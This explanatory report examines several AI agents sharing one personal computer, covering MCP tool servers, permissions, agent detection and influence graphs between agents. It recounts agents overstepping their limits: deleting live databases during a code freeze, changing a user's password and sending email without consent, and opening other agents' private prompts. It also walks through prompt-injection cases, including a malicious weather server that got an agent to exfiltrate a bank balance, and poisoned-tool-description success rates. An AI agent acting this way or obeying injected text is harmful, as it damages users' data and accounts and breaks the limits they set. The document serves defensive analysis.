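# Unintended actions when several AI agents share a personal computer

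## What agents, tools and hosts are, and whose authority they use

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent can also edit a file, run a command or press a button on a web page, and then use the result to choose its next step. Many people now keep several agents from different companies, installed at different times, on one personal computer. These agents work on the same files with the same logins, which sometimes leads to an action the user did not want.

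The example throughout is a laptop whose owner runs a small online shop and uses three agents. A browser assistant reads and clicks through pages in her browser, where she is logged in to her email, her bank and the shop's administration page. A coding assistant works on the shop's website and has a command line, so it can start any program on the laptop. A desktop client reads and writes files in her folders of invoices, contracts and price lists. She had a good reason for installing each agent, but nobody designed them to work together.

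### One request, from the user to the operating system

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how companies can find agents on employees' computers, defines an agent as a program that uses a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. This includes both commercial products and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

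An agent's host application is the program it runs in, such as a code editor, a browser or a desktop client. One host can offer several agents, so counting open windows can undercount the agents. According to JetBrains Research (2026), JetBrains code editors now offer Claude Agent, Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode in the same chat panel, and users can add dozens more.

A tool is a function that an agent can call to read or change something outside the model. Tools that change things make up a growing share of tool use. Some tools are part of the host, and others come from separate programs called tool servers. The most widely adopted way to connect agents to tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

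Suppose the shop owner asks her coding assistant to write setup instructions for the payment page, using the payment company's current documentation, and to save them in the website's folder. The assistant has one tool server for files and one for fetching web pages. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, trace a very similar request, and it runs like this:

1. The host application connects to both tool servers and asks each for a list of its tools. The lists contain names and descriptions in ordinary language.
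2. The host sends the model the owner's request together with these lists. The model usually runs on a provider's computers, though it can run on the laptop.
3. The model returns text. Here the text is a structured request to call the web-fetching tool with a certain address. The model itself opens no file and no connection.
4. The host passes the call to the tool server, perhaps after asking the owner for approval.
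5. The tool server, which is ordinary code, asks the operating system for a network connection. The operating system checks whether the program may have one and grants or refuses it.
6. The page's text travels back to the host, which adds it to everything the model has received so far and sends the whole to the model again.

The loop then repeats, this time with a call that writes a file. It ends when the model returns a final answer or the host stops it for running too long or making too many calls.

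In this sequence, the fetched page ends up in the same body of text as the owner's request. An action can be refused only at the host, the tool server or the operating system. MCP defines the messages and roles but, as Bühler and colleagues point out, leaves rule enforcement and user consent to the host application. Some agents edit files or make web requests from inside their own process, so no separate tool server can refuse those actions.

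### Child processes and HTTP servers

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July defines two standard ways for a host to reach a tool server. With "stdio", the host starts the server as a child process and exchanges lines of text with it over the server's standard input and output, the channels that every command-line program has. With "Streamable HTTP", the host sends each message as a web request to a single address.

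The server behind that address is an independent process that can have many clients, according to Atlas (2026), a set of personal technical notes. It may run on the same laptop or, as Anthropic describes for servers that people add to its Claude products, on the internet.

Whether a tool server runs as a host's child process or as a shared HTTP server affects how agents interfere with each other. If the shop owner's desktop client and code editor both list the same file server as a child process, each host runs its own copy, and neither copy has any record of what the other is doing. A single HTTP server could serve both hosts and put their changes in order, but it would need a way to check who is calling, since several programs can reach it.

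According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application talking to one local process. The July 2026 revision made the protocol stateless and removed sessions from the HTTP transport (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that must remember something between calls now issues an identifier, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. An HTTP server can therefore no longer use a protocol session to keep one agent's work separate from another's, so its developer has to build that separation from logins or from those identifiers.

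### Why the computer takes the agent for the user

When one program starts another on a personal computer, the operating system normally runs the new program under the same user account. When the shop owner starts her code editor, it runs under her account, and so do the tool server that the editor starts and each command that the coding assistant issues. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a local server "runs with your user account permissions" and can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. Bühler and colleagues find that many servers run this way, without isolation from the rest of the machine.

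Before opening or deleting a file, the operating system checks whether the requesting program's account has rights to it. It does not check whether a person or a model chose the action. If the owner deletes an invoice in her file manager, and the desktop client deletes another, both deletions reach the system as requests from a program running under her account. A log may record the program's name, which helps a little, but the coding assistant uses the same shells and utilities she uses. Even the overall pattern of activity is ambiguous because, as Canale and Soulis observe, both an agent and an ordinary package installer hold a connection to a remote service and run commands. The permission check can distinguish the agent from the owner only if she has set up a separate account for it.

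Hosts do offer narrower settings. In the documentation's example of a file server, the user lists the folders that the server may open, and the server's own code enforces the list. The operating system would still let the server process open any of the user's other files, so a fault in that code can remove the limit. The list also applies only to that server. If the shop owner restricts her desktop client to the invoices folder, the coding assistant can still open her contracts from its command line.

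The browser assistant's important authority comes from the accounts the user is logged into in the browser. Her bank's website receives the assistant's clicks under the same login as her own. Taking away the assistant's folder access would therefore leave her email as exposed as before. A remote tool server typically acts with a key or login token that she has granted it, and can do whatever that key or token allows.

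People grant this authority quickly. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026) describes packages that install a local tool server with a single click, about as easily as a browser extension. That click may start a program with all of the account's rights.

### Unintended and unauthorised actions

An unintended action is one that the user did not want, whether or not the agent had permission for it. An unauthorised action is one outside what the user or an administrator allowed that agent to do. The two often coincide, but each also occurs alone:

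- *Unintended only.* The shop owner asks the coding assistant to clear unused files out of the website's folder, and allows it to delete there. It deletes product photographs that no page uses yet. She had given permission for the deletion and did not want it.
- *Unauthorised only.* Suppose she also does the accounts for a firm whose administrator forbids new tool servers on any machine used for that work. She asks the desktop client for a feature that needs one, and the client installs it. She is pleased with the result. The administrator had ruled it out.
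- *Both.* She allows the browser assistant to read her email and never to send any. It sends her customer list to a stranger.

An action can be unauthorised even if no technical barrier prevents it. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Empty inputs had confused the agent. Its access rights allowed the deletion despite the freeze, so checking the machine's settings alone would not reveal the violation.

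### Three causes

Unintended actions on a shared computer come about in three main ways, and they call for different repairs.

Agents can interfere with each other even when each does what the owner asked. For example, the desktop client reads the shop's price list to add a column. Meanwhile, the coding assistant corrects two prices in the same file. The desktop client then saves its own version, which overwrites the corrections. To prevent this, the agents' changes have to be coordinated. A better model might not have helped, because neither agent had any information about the other.

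An agent can also misjudge its mandate, meaning what the user's request authorises it to do, as in the Replit deletion. Snyk's *Announcing Agentic Development Security (ADS)* (2026) describes another case, at a company it doesn't name. An agent trying to fix a routine problem had access to the wrong credentials and deleted a production database and its backups in under ten seconds, though nobody had deceived it. Snyk, which sells security software, blames the credentials and the lack of an approval step, both outside the model. Narrower access would have limited the damage even if the agent had made the same misjudgement.

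Finally, an agent can treat outside text as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. This can happen because, in the sixth step of the request above, the model receives the owner's request, the tool descriptions and the fetched page as one body of text. Hosts can label the parts, but the model still has to work out from the text which sentences express the owner's wishes and which are just material to work on. If a page or an email contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may act on it. Bühler and colleagues judge that safeguards within the model are not enough on their own, because attackers can write prompts that get even current models to ignore them.

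Web pages and emails are the most obvious sources of injected instructions, but tool descriptions can also contain them, and the host passes those descriptions to the model before any work begins. When several tool servers are connected, a tool description from one server can change how the agent uses a tool from another, benign server. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (June 2026) reported 392 confirmed cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions on developers' machines. These findings do not establish that an agent followed the injected instructions.

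### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is dangerous because of the authority the agent already has. A stranger who emails the shop owner cannot open her contracts folder, but her desktop client can. If she asks the client to deal with the message, and a sentence in it leads the client to put a contract into the reply, the client has used her rights on the stranger's behalf. In computer security, a program led to use its own authority for a party that lacks that authority is called a confused deputy, a term older than language models.

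In this example, the system verified that the client could open the contract, but nobody checked whether the party behind the request was entitled to it. A fix has to make the access decision depend on that party too. For instance, the host could ask the owner for approval before any file leaves the laptop in response to an outside message.

Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem overlap, but either can occur without the other. An injected sentence that only makes the agent produce a false summary involves no borrowed authority, and Bühler and colleagues leave such cases aside because access control cannot prevent them. A local HTTP tool server that accepts requests from any program on the laptop can act as a confused deputy even if no model has misinterpreted its input.

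Harm can also occur without any confusion. The same researchers show a tool server, ostensibly for Google Maps, whose code contacts a different internet address when an agent calls one of its functions. The agent's request was sensible, but nothing checked whether the server's connections matched its stated purpose. Their fix is to make each server declare the files, networks and secrets it needs, and to block everything else.

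### How many computers run several agents

To show how far agents have spread, Canale and Soulis cite an industry measurement by Snyk of nearly 10,000 developer environments. It found that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments (programs such as Cursor, Windsurf or Copilot) and 50.8% had at least one MCP server. Snyk published the figures on 23 June 2026, the same day it announced a product for this risk. This commercial interest doesn't justify discarding the figures, but it makes Snyk's method worth checking, and the published pages give few details about it.

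Snyk gives two versions of its headline figure, the share of developers with two or more environments. One is 43%, with 37% having three or more. The other, from a product announcement published the same day, is 80%. Since 43 and 37 add up to 80, the 43% may be the share with exactly two. If it is the share with two or more, as worded, only 6% would have exactly two while 37% had three or more, which would be an odd distribution. Snyk does not explain the discrepancy. It is safe to say that at least 43% have two or more, because that is true under either reading.

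It is also unclear whether these programs were running or merely present. A Snyk press release (2026), which gives the sample size as nearly 9,700, says developers run them "simultaneously" but does not explain how this was measured. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) describes the data as anonymised telemetry. The company's public scanner, Snyk Agent Scan, finds tool servers through their configurations. If the telemetry was collected in a similar way, which Snyk does not state, it could include programs that their owners stopped using months ago.

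The sample includes only developers. Snyk does not give its sampling method, and machines that send data to a security company may well differ from other developers' machines. Snyk also counts coding environments rather than agents. One code editor can hold four agents, and a browser assistant is not a coding environment at all. The shop owner's laptop, with its three agents, might count as a single environment.

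A second source supports this, at least for developers. Canale and Soulis report that Claude Code reached 66% and GitHub Copilot 59% among coding agents in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, which had more than 30,000 respondents. If both percentages are shares of the same group of users, at least a quarter of that group uses both agents, though not necessarily on one computer.

There is little evidence about everyone else. Canale and Soulis write that desktop agents are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers, but they give no figure.

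## Listing the agents on a computer and what each can reach

A laptop's owner has to check which agents are on it, because no survey can establish that for a particular machine. She needs to list the agents, then record what each one can change and what it reads. If an agent is missing from the list, the record will also omit it and every route that runs through it.

### Six places to look

The shop owner can search six places, listed here roughly from the most obvious to the easiest to forget. Most of the Windows details below come from Canale and Soulis, who built an open-source program called Agent Detector to find agents on company laptops.

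1. *Installed programs.* The system's list of applications reveals desktop clients, code editors with built-in agents, and programs such as Ollama that run a model on the laptop itself. Command-line agents often arrive through a package manager (npm for JavaScript, pip for Python), so she should check those lists as well. This step misses any agent without an installer, such as a home-made script. Leftover folders can also mislead. Agent Detector once reported remains of GitHub's command-line agent on a machine that didn't have it, because the Copilot inside the code editor now uses the same folder.
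2. *Browser extensions.* Each browser has a page that lists its extensions and their permissions. Some browser assistants appear there and nowhere else. Code editors have extensions too, and many coding assistants come in that form. The page misses assistants that are part of the browser itself, as in Perplexity's Comet. It also leaves out the accounts the browser is logged in to.
3. *Settings files.* User-level files sit in the owner's home or application-data folder, and most hosts have a fixed place for them. They reveal which tool servers a host will start, even when nothing is running. Project-level files sit inside a project's own folder and can add further servers for that project alone. She has to check every project, which is easy to skip: Agent Detector reads only the user-level files. The same search should cover skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts,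 that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Snyk counted up to 135 of them on one developer's machine. A script with everything written into its own code has no settings file to find.
4. *Running processes and their children.* A process viewer that shows parents and children reveals which host started which tool server, and which shells the agent opened. This is the best chance of catching a home-made agent. It misses whatever isn't running at that moment, and an agent that edits files from inside its own process may have no children to show. Without administrator rights the owner sees only her own account's processes. A running process is also weak evidence of use. With those rights, Canale and Soulis found two background services, from Claude Desktop and the Codex application, that run whether or not anyone is using the programs.
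5. *Listening ports.* A port is a numbered address at which a program accepts connections. The list of open ports, with the program behind each, reveals HTTP tool servers and local model programs. It misses every tool server that a host runs as a child process over stdio, since those need no port.
6. *Scheduled tasks.* These are programs the system will start later, perhaps with nobody at the keyboard. Canale and Soulis mention scheduling among the things an agent can do by itself, yet no part of their detector reads the task list. An agent that runs for five seconds each night would escape nearly any search of running processes, while its entry in the task list stays there all day. Timers that a host application keeps internally do not show up in this list.

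Companies can automate part of the search. Defender for Endpoint, a security product for managed devices, has a preview feature that finds local agents and their tool servers. According to Microsoft, it works from a list of supported products, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Desktop and Cursor. The list has no browser assistants, so the feature would miss one of the shop owner's three agents. It also counts one agent per user, device and agent type, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears as a single entry, even though each folder can have its own settings.

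Each entry includes the process, the user, any tool servers that Defender detected, and whether the agent is set to approve actions automatically. Microsoft also publishes sample queries that trace a path from an agent to its device, then to the users with credentials on that device, and then to the resources those users can reach. None of the samples traces a path from one agent to another.

### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

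Canale and Soulis sort the evidence of agents on a Windows machine into six layers. *Identity* covers a program's name, location and signature. *Runtime structure* covers its command line and its parent and child processes. *Network* covers its connections and listening ports. *Installation* covers the records and packages left from installing it, and *configuration* covers its settings and tool server definitions. *History* covers the traces Windows keeps of past runs and the dates on an agent's own history folders.

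They also distinguish nine classes of agent and related software. The last column of this table lists the layers where each class normally leaves no signal of its own.

| Class | Examples | Layers without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | None |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | None |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | None |
| Agents inside ordinary code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | None |
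| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | None |
| Agentic browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Network |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, Browser Use | Identity, history |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Identity, installation, history |
| Supporting infrastructure | Tool servers, automated browsers | History |

Agent Detector deliberately ignores browser connections because a browser that contacts a model service may just have a chat page open.

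The classes overlap. Claude Code, for example, can run inside a code editor and start tool servers, so one piece of work can appear in three rows. On their own workstation, Canale and Soulis found evidence of Claude Code in all six layers. A short Python script built to behave the same way left evidence in two layers, through its connection to a model service and the shell it had started. The other layers showed only Python itself, which many harmless programs use.

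### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis argue that a home-made agent, which has no product name, cannot be recognised by its behaviour alone. They distinguish a running program's behaviour, such as its tree of processes and the timing of its connections, from the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. For example, one program might send requests to a model service and pass commands to a shell, while its twin is the same script but contacts a public index of software packages instead of the model service.

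Any detector *f* that uses only β must classify *a* and *b* the same way, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b* as an agent.

Canale and Soulis themselves call the logic trivial. How much it matters depends on how many scripts on an ordinary machine closely resemble agents, and on how much of their behaviour a detector examines. Timing might still separate most real agents from most real scripts, because a model's answer arrives in a characteristic stream and the next command tends to follow once the stream ends. Canale and Soulis leave that possibility open; they tested whether simple rules about processes and connections are enough.

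Agent Detector combines the two kinds of evidence. It reports a probable agent when a process is connected to a known model service and has a shell or interpreter as a child or grandchild process. It identifies the service from address ranges that a provider reserves for its models, or from the computer's DNS cache, a temporary record of the internet names that programs have looked up.

### The test on one workstation

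Canale and Soulis tried this on a Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection open to a real model service, sent it a request with an invalid key every five seconds, and passed a harmless command to a shell each time. One worked intermittently, one used a local model, and one drove a browser instead of a shell. The AI components were a program with a library for running models, a tool server by itself, and a script that contacted a model but had no tools. Three of the benign workloads exactly matched agents. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package, and the last was a loop of harmless commands that had inherited a setting agents normally use.

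They ran everything five times as a standard user and five times as an administrator, with three scans in each 24-second observation period. For comparison they used one detector that knew only product names and two that knew only behaviour. These are the standard-user results, counting whatever happened in most of the five runs:

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | False alarms (of 9) |
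|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. The name-based detector found the real agents on the laptop but could not detect the synthetic ones, because none of them was a known product.

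I would be wrong to read the bottom row as a score out of 12 for detectors in general.

The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three out of five runs, and it found 11 when run as administrator. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after seeing it fail on this same set. An earlier version raised a false alarm about the loop with the inherited setting, and another missed all four agents whose providers share their network addresses with other services. Those five cases show that the corrections work, but they can't count as new tests. The benign set has only nine workloads. Even if they were a random sample of ordinary work, which they weren't, zero alarms out of nine would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about a third.

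Most of the remaining limits concern timing. When Canale and Soulis scanned the intermittent agent 40 times at random moments, Agent Detector reported it 15 times. Connections to providers behind a shared content network are even harder to detect. The network's addresses also serve unrelated websites, so the detector can identify the connection only while the provider's name is in the DNS cache. In their measurements, the name stayed in the cache for at most about five minutes, and for a minute or less with OpenAI, while the connections stayed open. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that uses such a provider.

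Some agents were never detected. One ran inside WSL 2, the virtual machine in which Windows runs Linux programs, and its processes and connections never appeared in the Windows lists. Another reached its model through an intermediary that wasn't in the detector's catalogue. These results come from one workstation with imitation agents, so they are better evidence of what each method misses than of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

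Unlike an hourly scan, the shop owner can give each agent she knows about a small task and look at the processes while it works. For agents she doesn't know about, she has to rely on the other five places, and she should look inside WSL separately if she uses it.

### What each agent can write, and what it reads

The next step is to turn the list into a table with a row for each resource, such as a folder, a settings file, a database or a local service. One column lists the agents that can write to the resource, and the other lists those that read it or run what is in it.

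The tools that a host displays are a poor guide to filling in the first column. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, had a commercial coding agent list its own tools during one session and sort them into ten kinds of effect, from writing a file to contacting a person. It listed 143 tools, only 43 of which were visible at the start. Those 43 covered all ten effects, and the shell alone covered five, including writing files, starting processes and reaching the network. Removing every other tool for those five effects therefore prevented none of them. The other five effects needed a credential that the shell didn't have.

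The exact numbers come from a single session in which the agent sorted the tools by their descriptions, so they may not apply to other sessions. Even so, it seems safe to put an agent with an unrestricted command line in the "can write" column for everything its user account can change.

Observing agents as they run helps more with listing what each can reach than with listing the agents themselves. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a way to record which programs an agent starts, which files it opens and which hosts it contacts during a run. In one run, the agent's own record contained only a command to search Google Scholar and an error message, while the system-level record showed that the script had read its own file and contacted no host. Such a recording can add an entry to the table, but it can't justify leaving one out, because the agent may open something else in a later run.

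Agents sometimes open files that their task doesn't require. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports an experiment with teams of coding agents that had not been instructed to read each other's private prompts. After the researchers replaced the sensitive files with placeholders, an agent still opened another agent's prompt in 66% of runs. These agents were working as a team, which may have made them more likely to open each other's files than three unrelated products would be. Still, an agent's having no reason to look somewhere is weak grounds for leaving that cell empty.

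Settings and instruction files need separate rows because they affect what an agent is allowed to do or tries to do. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found two coding agents that each protected their own settings but not the other's. Moving security settings into managed files outside the project folder helps only narrowly, and someone has to do it correctly for each agent.

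### Drawing the arrows

After filling in the table, the owner draws an arrow from agent X to agent Y if X can change something that Y obeys (such as an instruction file), executes (such as a script) or relies on (such as a price list).

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a similar graph for companies, but with a looser rule that links U to V whenever U can write a resource that V can read. Where two agents can communicate directly, it assumes influence in both directions, because the reply to a delegated task can affect the agent that delegated it. This second rule is worth copying, but the first would be less useful on a laptop where all the agents run under one account. Unless something restricts them, each can read nearly everything, so nearly every pair would be linked and the owner would learn little about where to start. The narrower rule gives her a shorter list but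 requires some judgement about what each agent uses. If she is unsure about a link, drawing it as a dotted arrow is better than leaving it out.

Suppose the browser assistant saves files to the Downloads folder. The desktop client reads Downloads and writes to the project folder, which holds the shop's website. The coding assistant reads the project folder and runs commands. For now, suppose also that the coding assistant's commands can write only inside the project folder, and that the desktop client never reads that folder.

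| Resource | Who can write to it | Who reads it or runs what is in it | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder | Browser assistant | Desktop client | Browser assistant → desktop client |
| Project folder | Desktop client, coding assistant | Coding assistant | Desktop client → coding assistant |
| Invoices folder | Desktop client | Desktop client | None |

Three agents form six ordered pairs, since influence from X to Y is different from influence from Y to X. Two pairs have a direct arrow. The two arrows in sequence connect a third pair, from the browser assistant to the coding assistant, so the first agent can reach the second in three of the six pairs.

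The owner is likely to overlook the third pair. Her browser assistant has no command line, and she may have chosen it partly for that reason. But it can save a supplier's product sheet to Downloads, the desktop client can save a summary of it in the project folder, and the coding assistant can read the summary and run a command because of it. Text from a web page can therefore influence which commands run on her computer.

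If she removes the desktop client's write access to the project folder, only one pair is left, from the browser assistant to the desktop client. She then has to move summaries into the project herself, which is a nuisance but lets her read them first. Stopping the client from reading Downloads would also leave one pair, but it would be the worse choice because the client also reads invoices from strangers, and anything in them could still reach the command line.

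In longer chains, a larger share of the reachable pairs are indirect. A chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 arrows and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 reachable ordered pairs, so ten agents with nine arrows have 45. Adding an arrow from the last agent back to the first makes all 90 ordered pairs reachable.

The simplifying assumption about the coding assistant matters for the same reason. If its command line is unrestricted, it can also change the client's invoices and the browser assistant's settings. This adds arrows from the coding assistant to both other agents, making all six pairs reachable. Removing the client's access to the project folder then leaves three reachable pairs, none of which ends at the coding assistant. This still protects the command line from web text unless there is a second route, such as the price list that the client and the coding assistant both edited in the earlier example.

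Software can trace such routes automatically in some settings. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses the code of agent programs to check whether text from a prompt could pass through several agents and end up in the arguments of a sensitive tool. That suits a developer who has the code of the whole system, but the shop owner has three separate products, so she will probably have to draw her graph by hand.

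### Possibility and probability

An arrow shows that influence is possible, but not how likely it is, and the number of arrows doesn't measure danger. For the web page to affect the command line, the browser assistant has to save the text, the client has to carry the relevant part into the project, and the coding assistant has to act on it, and any of these steps may fail. If each step happened one time in ten, independently of the others, the whole sequence would happen one time in a thousand. But independence is a poor assumption if someone wrote the text to get it through all three steps.

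The owner can delete some arrows by checking whether each connection would work. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) sets three conditions for a link between two skills. The second skill must accept the type of data the first produces, and the agent must be able to both see that output and supply the second skill's input. On the laptop, these conditions would remove an arrow that depends on a file format the desktop client cannot open. Meeting all three conditions shows only that a channel exists.

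A missing arrow deserves more suspicion than an extra one, because the inventory may be incomplete. Takashita had this problem with a program that traces which parts of an application can reach dangerous functions. On a second application, the program first reported three such parts, then 11 after Takashita fixed two gaps in its coverage. The shop owner's table will have gaps too, and it goes out of date whenever she adds an agent, connects a tool server or gives an agent access to another folder.

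## Checking what an agent can do with several tools at once

The arrows on the shop owner's graph run between agents, but a single agent with several tools can complete the same kind of chain by itself. Suppose her desktop client has three tools: one reads her contracts, one fetches web pages and one sends email. A sentence on a web page can then lead the client to open a contract and email it to a stranger. Each permission seems harmless on its own because the contract tool cannot send anything, the web tool cannot read the contracts, and the email tool sends only the text it receives.

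An agent can combine tools that have no connection to each other, because the model receives the output of one tool and can copy it into the next call. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this capability chaining and gives the example of a file-reading tool combined with an email tool. If a host requests permission for one tool at a time, each answer can be sensible even though nobody has considered the sequence.

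Two combinations of tools matter most. An agent can be made to leak private data when it has a tool that reads the data, a source of outside text and a way to send something out. Outside text can also steer the agent into making a change, which requires only a source of that text and a tool that can change something.

### How one tool's text affects calls to another

The model chooses each call from its context, which is all the text the host has sent it so far, including tool descriptions and results. Some servers also provide prompt templates, which are ready-made requests that the user can select.

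A server's text can therefore affect the agent's calls to other servers, even if the agent never calls that server's own tools. For example, a tool server that the shop owner connected months ago and forgot about can still influence how her client uses the other servers.

Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, demonstrated this with one author's real account at Monzo, a British bank. They connected Claude Desktop to a server for the account and to a weather server they had made by adding fewer than 25 lines to an official example. The user selected the weather server's prompt template, which presented the bank balance as useful for personalised advice. The agent got the balance from the bank's server, which worked correctly throughout. It then passed the balance to a tool on the weather server, which sent it to an outside address.

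This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. Claude Desktop also asked for approval before every call, including the last one, and Croce and South assumed that a user would accept. That may be true of many users, but they didn't test it. The demonstration does show that each approval request covered a single call, and that nothing checked whether the weather server should receive bank data.

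To address that gap, they propose that each server declare at installation which other servers it needs to work with, and that users be able to mark a server as sensitive to restrict what it exchanges with the rest. The host could enforce both rules because the servers can reach each other only through it. They also suggest signing servers. A signature would identify the publisher and reveal tampering, but it wouldn't stop a publisher who meant harm from the start.

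### What the 2025 measurements establish

In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often such attacks work. They describe 31 attacks in four classes: instructions in tool descriptions, instructions in outside data or tool results, malicious users of a shared server, and weaknesses of language models themselves. For 27 of the attacks, they report success rates of 30% to 100%, based on ten runs each.

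Three of the attacks show how one tool's description can affect the use of other tools. Guo and colleagues tried them against harmless tools, again with ten runs each. They counted a run as a success if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result that the tool's maker wanted.

| What the malicious description does | Weather tool | Web-fetching tool | Server-search tool | Tool-running tool |
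|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes how the agent uses the harmless tool | 80% | 70% | Not given | Not given |
| Claims that the harmless tool is out of date | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Claims to be the best tool for the job | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, so the differences between cells mean little. The general result is better supported, because the wording had the intended effect in at least half the runs in every cell.

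Guo and colleagues also combine success rate, risk level, persistence and difficulty into a score out of ten. They weight each factor by how much it varies across the attacks, which produces odd rankings. Secretly adding to a file scores 8.38 and secretly reading one scores 3.85, although both attacks succeeded in all ten runs and differ only in whether their effects last. The shop owner is unlikely to consider a stolen customer list less than half as serious as an altered file, so the success rates are more useful to her than the scores.

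The agent needed confirmation to delete files or run code, but not to read or create files. This matters for her review because a chain of actions that only read or created files could run without any confirmation.

The study dates from 2025 and doesn't name the model behind the agent. Acharya and Gupta cite the MCPTox benchmark, in which malicious tool descriptions succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, in 72.8% of cases. They attribute this to the model's skill at following instructions, so more capable models may not resist better. The owner can't infer from either figure how often her present agents would obey such text.

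### A list of threats and the missing checks

Acharya and Gupta collected the attacks described in earlier research into 23 entries under seven headings. The last column of this table adds, for each heading, a check that would address those attacks.

| Heading | Entries | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 4 | A description contains instructions for the agent | Review descriptions before the model receives them |
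| Changes after approval | 3 | A tool's description changes once the user has accepted it | Compare it with the approved version |
| Leaks between servers | 4 | Data from one server ends up in a request to another | Limit which servers may receive which data |
| Privilege escalation | 3 | Harmless calls combine into a harmful sequence | Judge the sequence as well as each call |
| Misplaced trust in servers | 3 | A server imitates a trusted one | Verify the publisher and the software it depends on |
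| Manipulated context | 3 | False information enters an agent's long-term memory | Record where stored information came from |
| Protocol weaknesses | 3 | Someone sends a captured message again | Authenticate messages and refuse repeats |

The list shows what researchers have described, which may differ from what happens most often. Part of it is also out of date, because one entry, session hijacking, depends on protocol sessions that MCP has since dropped. By the paper's count, none of 12 existing defences covers more than 34% of the list. Capability chaining has also had little testing. Of the three benchmarks compared in the paper, two cover it in part and one does not cover it at all.

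### The growing use of tools that act

Both dangerous combinations need a tool that sends or changes something. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined how common such tools are. Stein verified 19,388 of 73,338 possible MCP servers found on the code-sharing site GitHub and in the Smithery registry. The verified servers offered 177,436 tools.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the labels.

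Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the main package registries for JavaScript and Python, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, although Acharya and Gupta repeat the 65% as if it described all tools.

The estimate counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. A server with one reading tool and nine writing tools adds nine times as much to the action total as to the perception total, even if agents only use it to read. Download counts also leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chat products, and about 90% of downloads are of servers for software work. Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect what developers try out. The rise is large enough that I expect better data would still show some of it, but it is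 stronger evidence about coding assistants than about browser assistants.

The categories are also too broad for counting dangerous combinations. Perception includes both internal databases and internet search, so it mixes private data with outside text, and action mixes sending information with changing things. The figures for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, are more informative. These tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads involved the ability to act. A tool that controls a logged-in browser can complete either combination by itself, because it can read private pages, bring in strangers' text, submit forms and change account settings.

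### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also combine its tools in harmful ways when nobody has planted any text. Acharya and Gupta describe "context bleed", in which information from one server stays in the context and ends up in a request to another. For example, the shop owner might ask her client to read a confidential contract and then search the web for cheaper suppliers. The client might include the agreed price in the search, sending it off her laptop although she never asked for that.

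Instinct, a personal assistant made by Spear Street Technology, takes requests by text message and works through its own browser and the accounts that users connect. Heute's *KI-Agent mit Kreditkarte verprasst Hunderte Euro*, an Austrian report that draws on The Atlantic at second hand, says that Instinct can enter login codes that arrive by email without human involvement. Websites send these codes to check that whoever has the password also controls the inbox. An agent with access to both passes both checks, so permission to read email can in practice also let it log in to other accounts.

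Something similar reportedly happened in Meta's internal tests of Hatch, a consumer agent. According to a report by The Information, cited in Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, an employee complained in August 2026 that Hatch had accessed Gmail and then changed the password of the employee's account on a health-tracking website without consent. In other tests, Hatch sent an email without permission and moved travel points into a hotel account instead of doing the expected task. Kumari mentions no attacker behind any of these actions.

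Kumari quotes no statement from Meta, so these remain reported incidents. Kumari also reports that Meta has built a mandatory approval step for sensitive actions and a separate store for password-reset links and login codes. The separate store is a sensible fix for the password case because it lets an agent read ordinary mail without being able to take over accounts.

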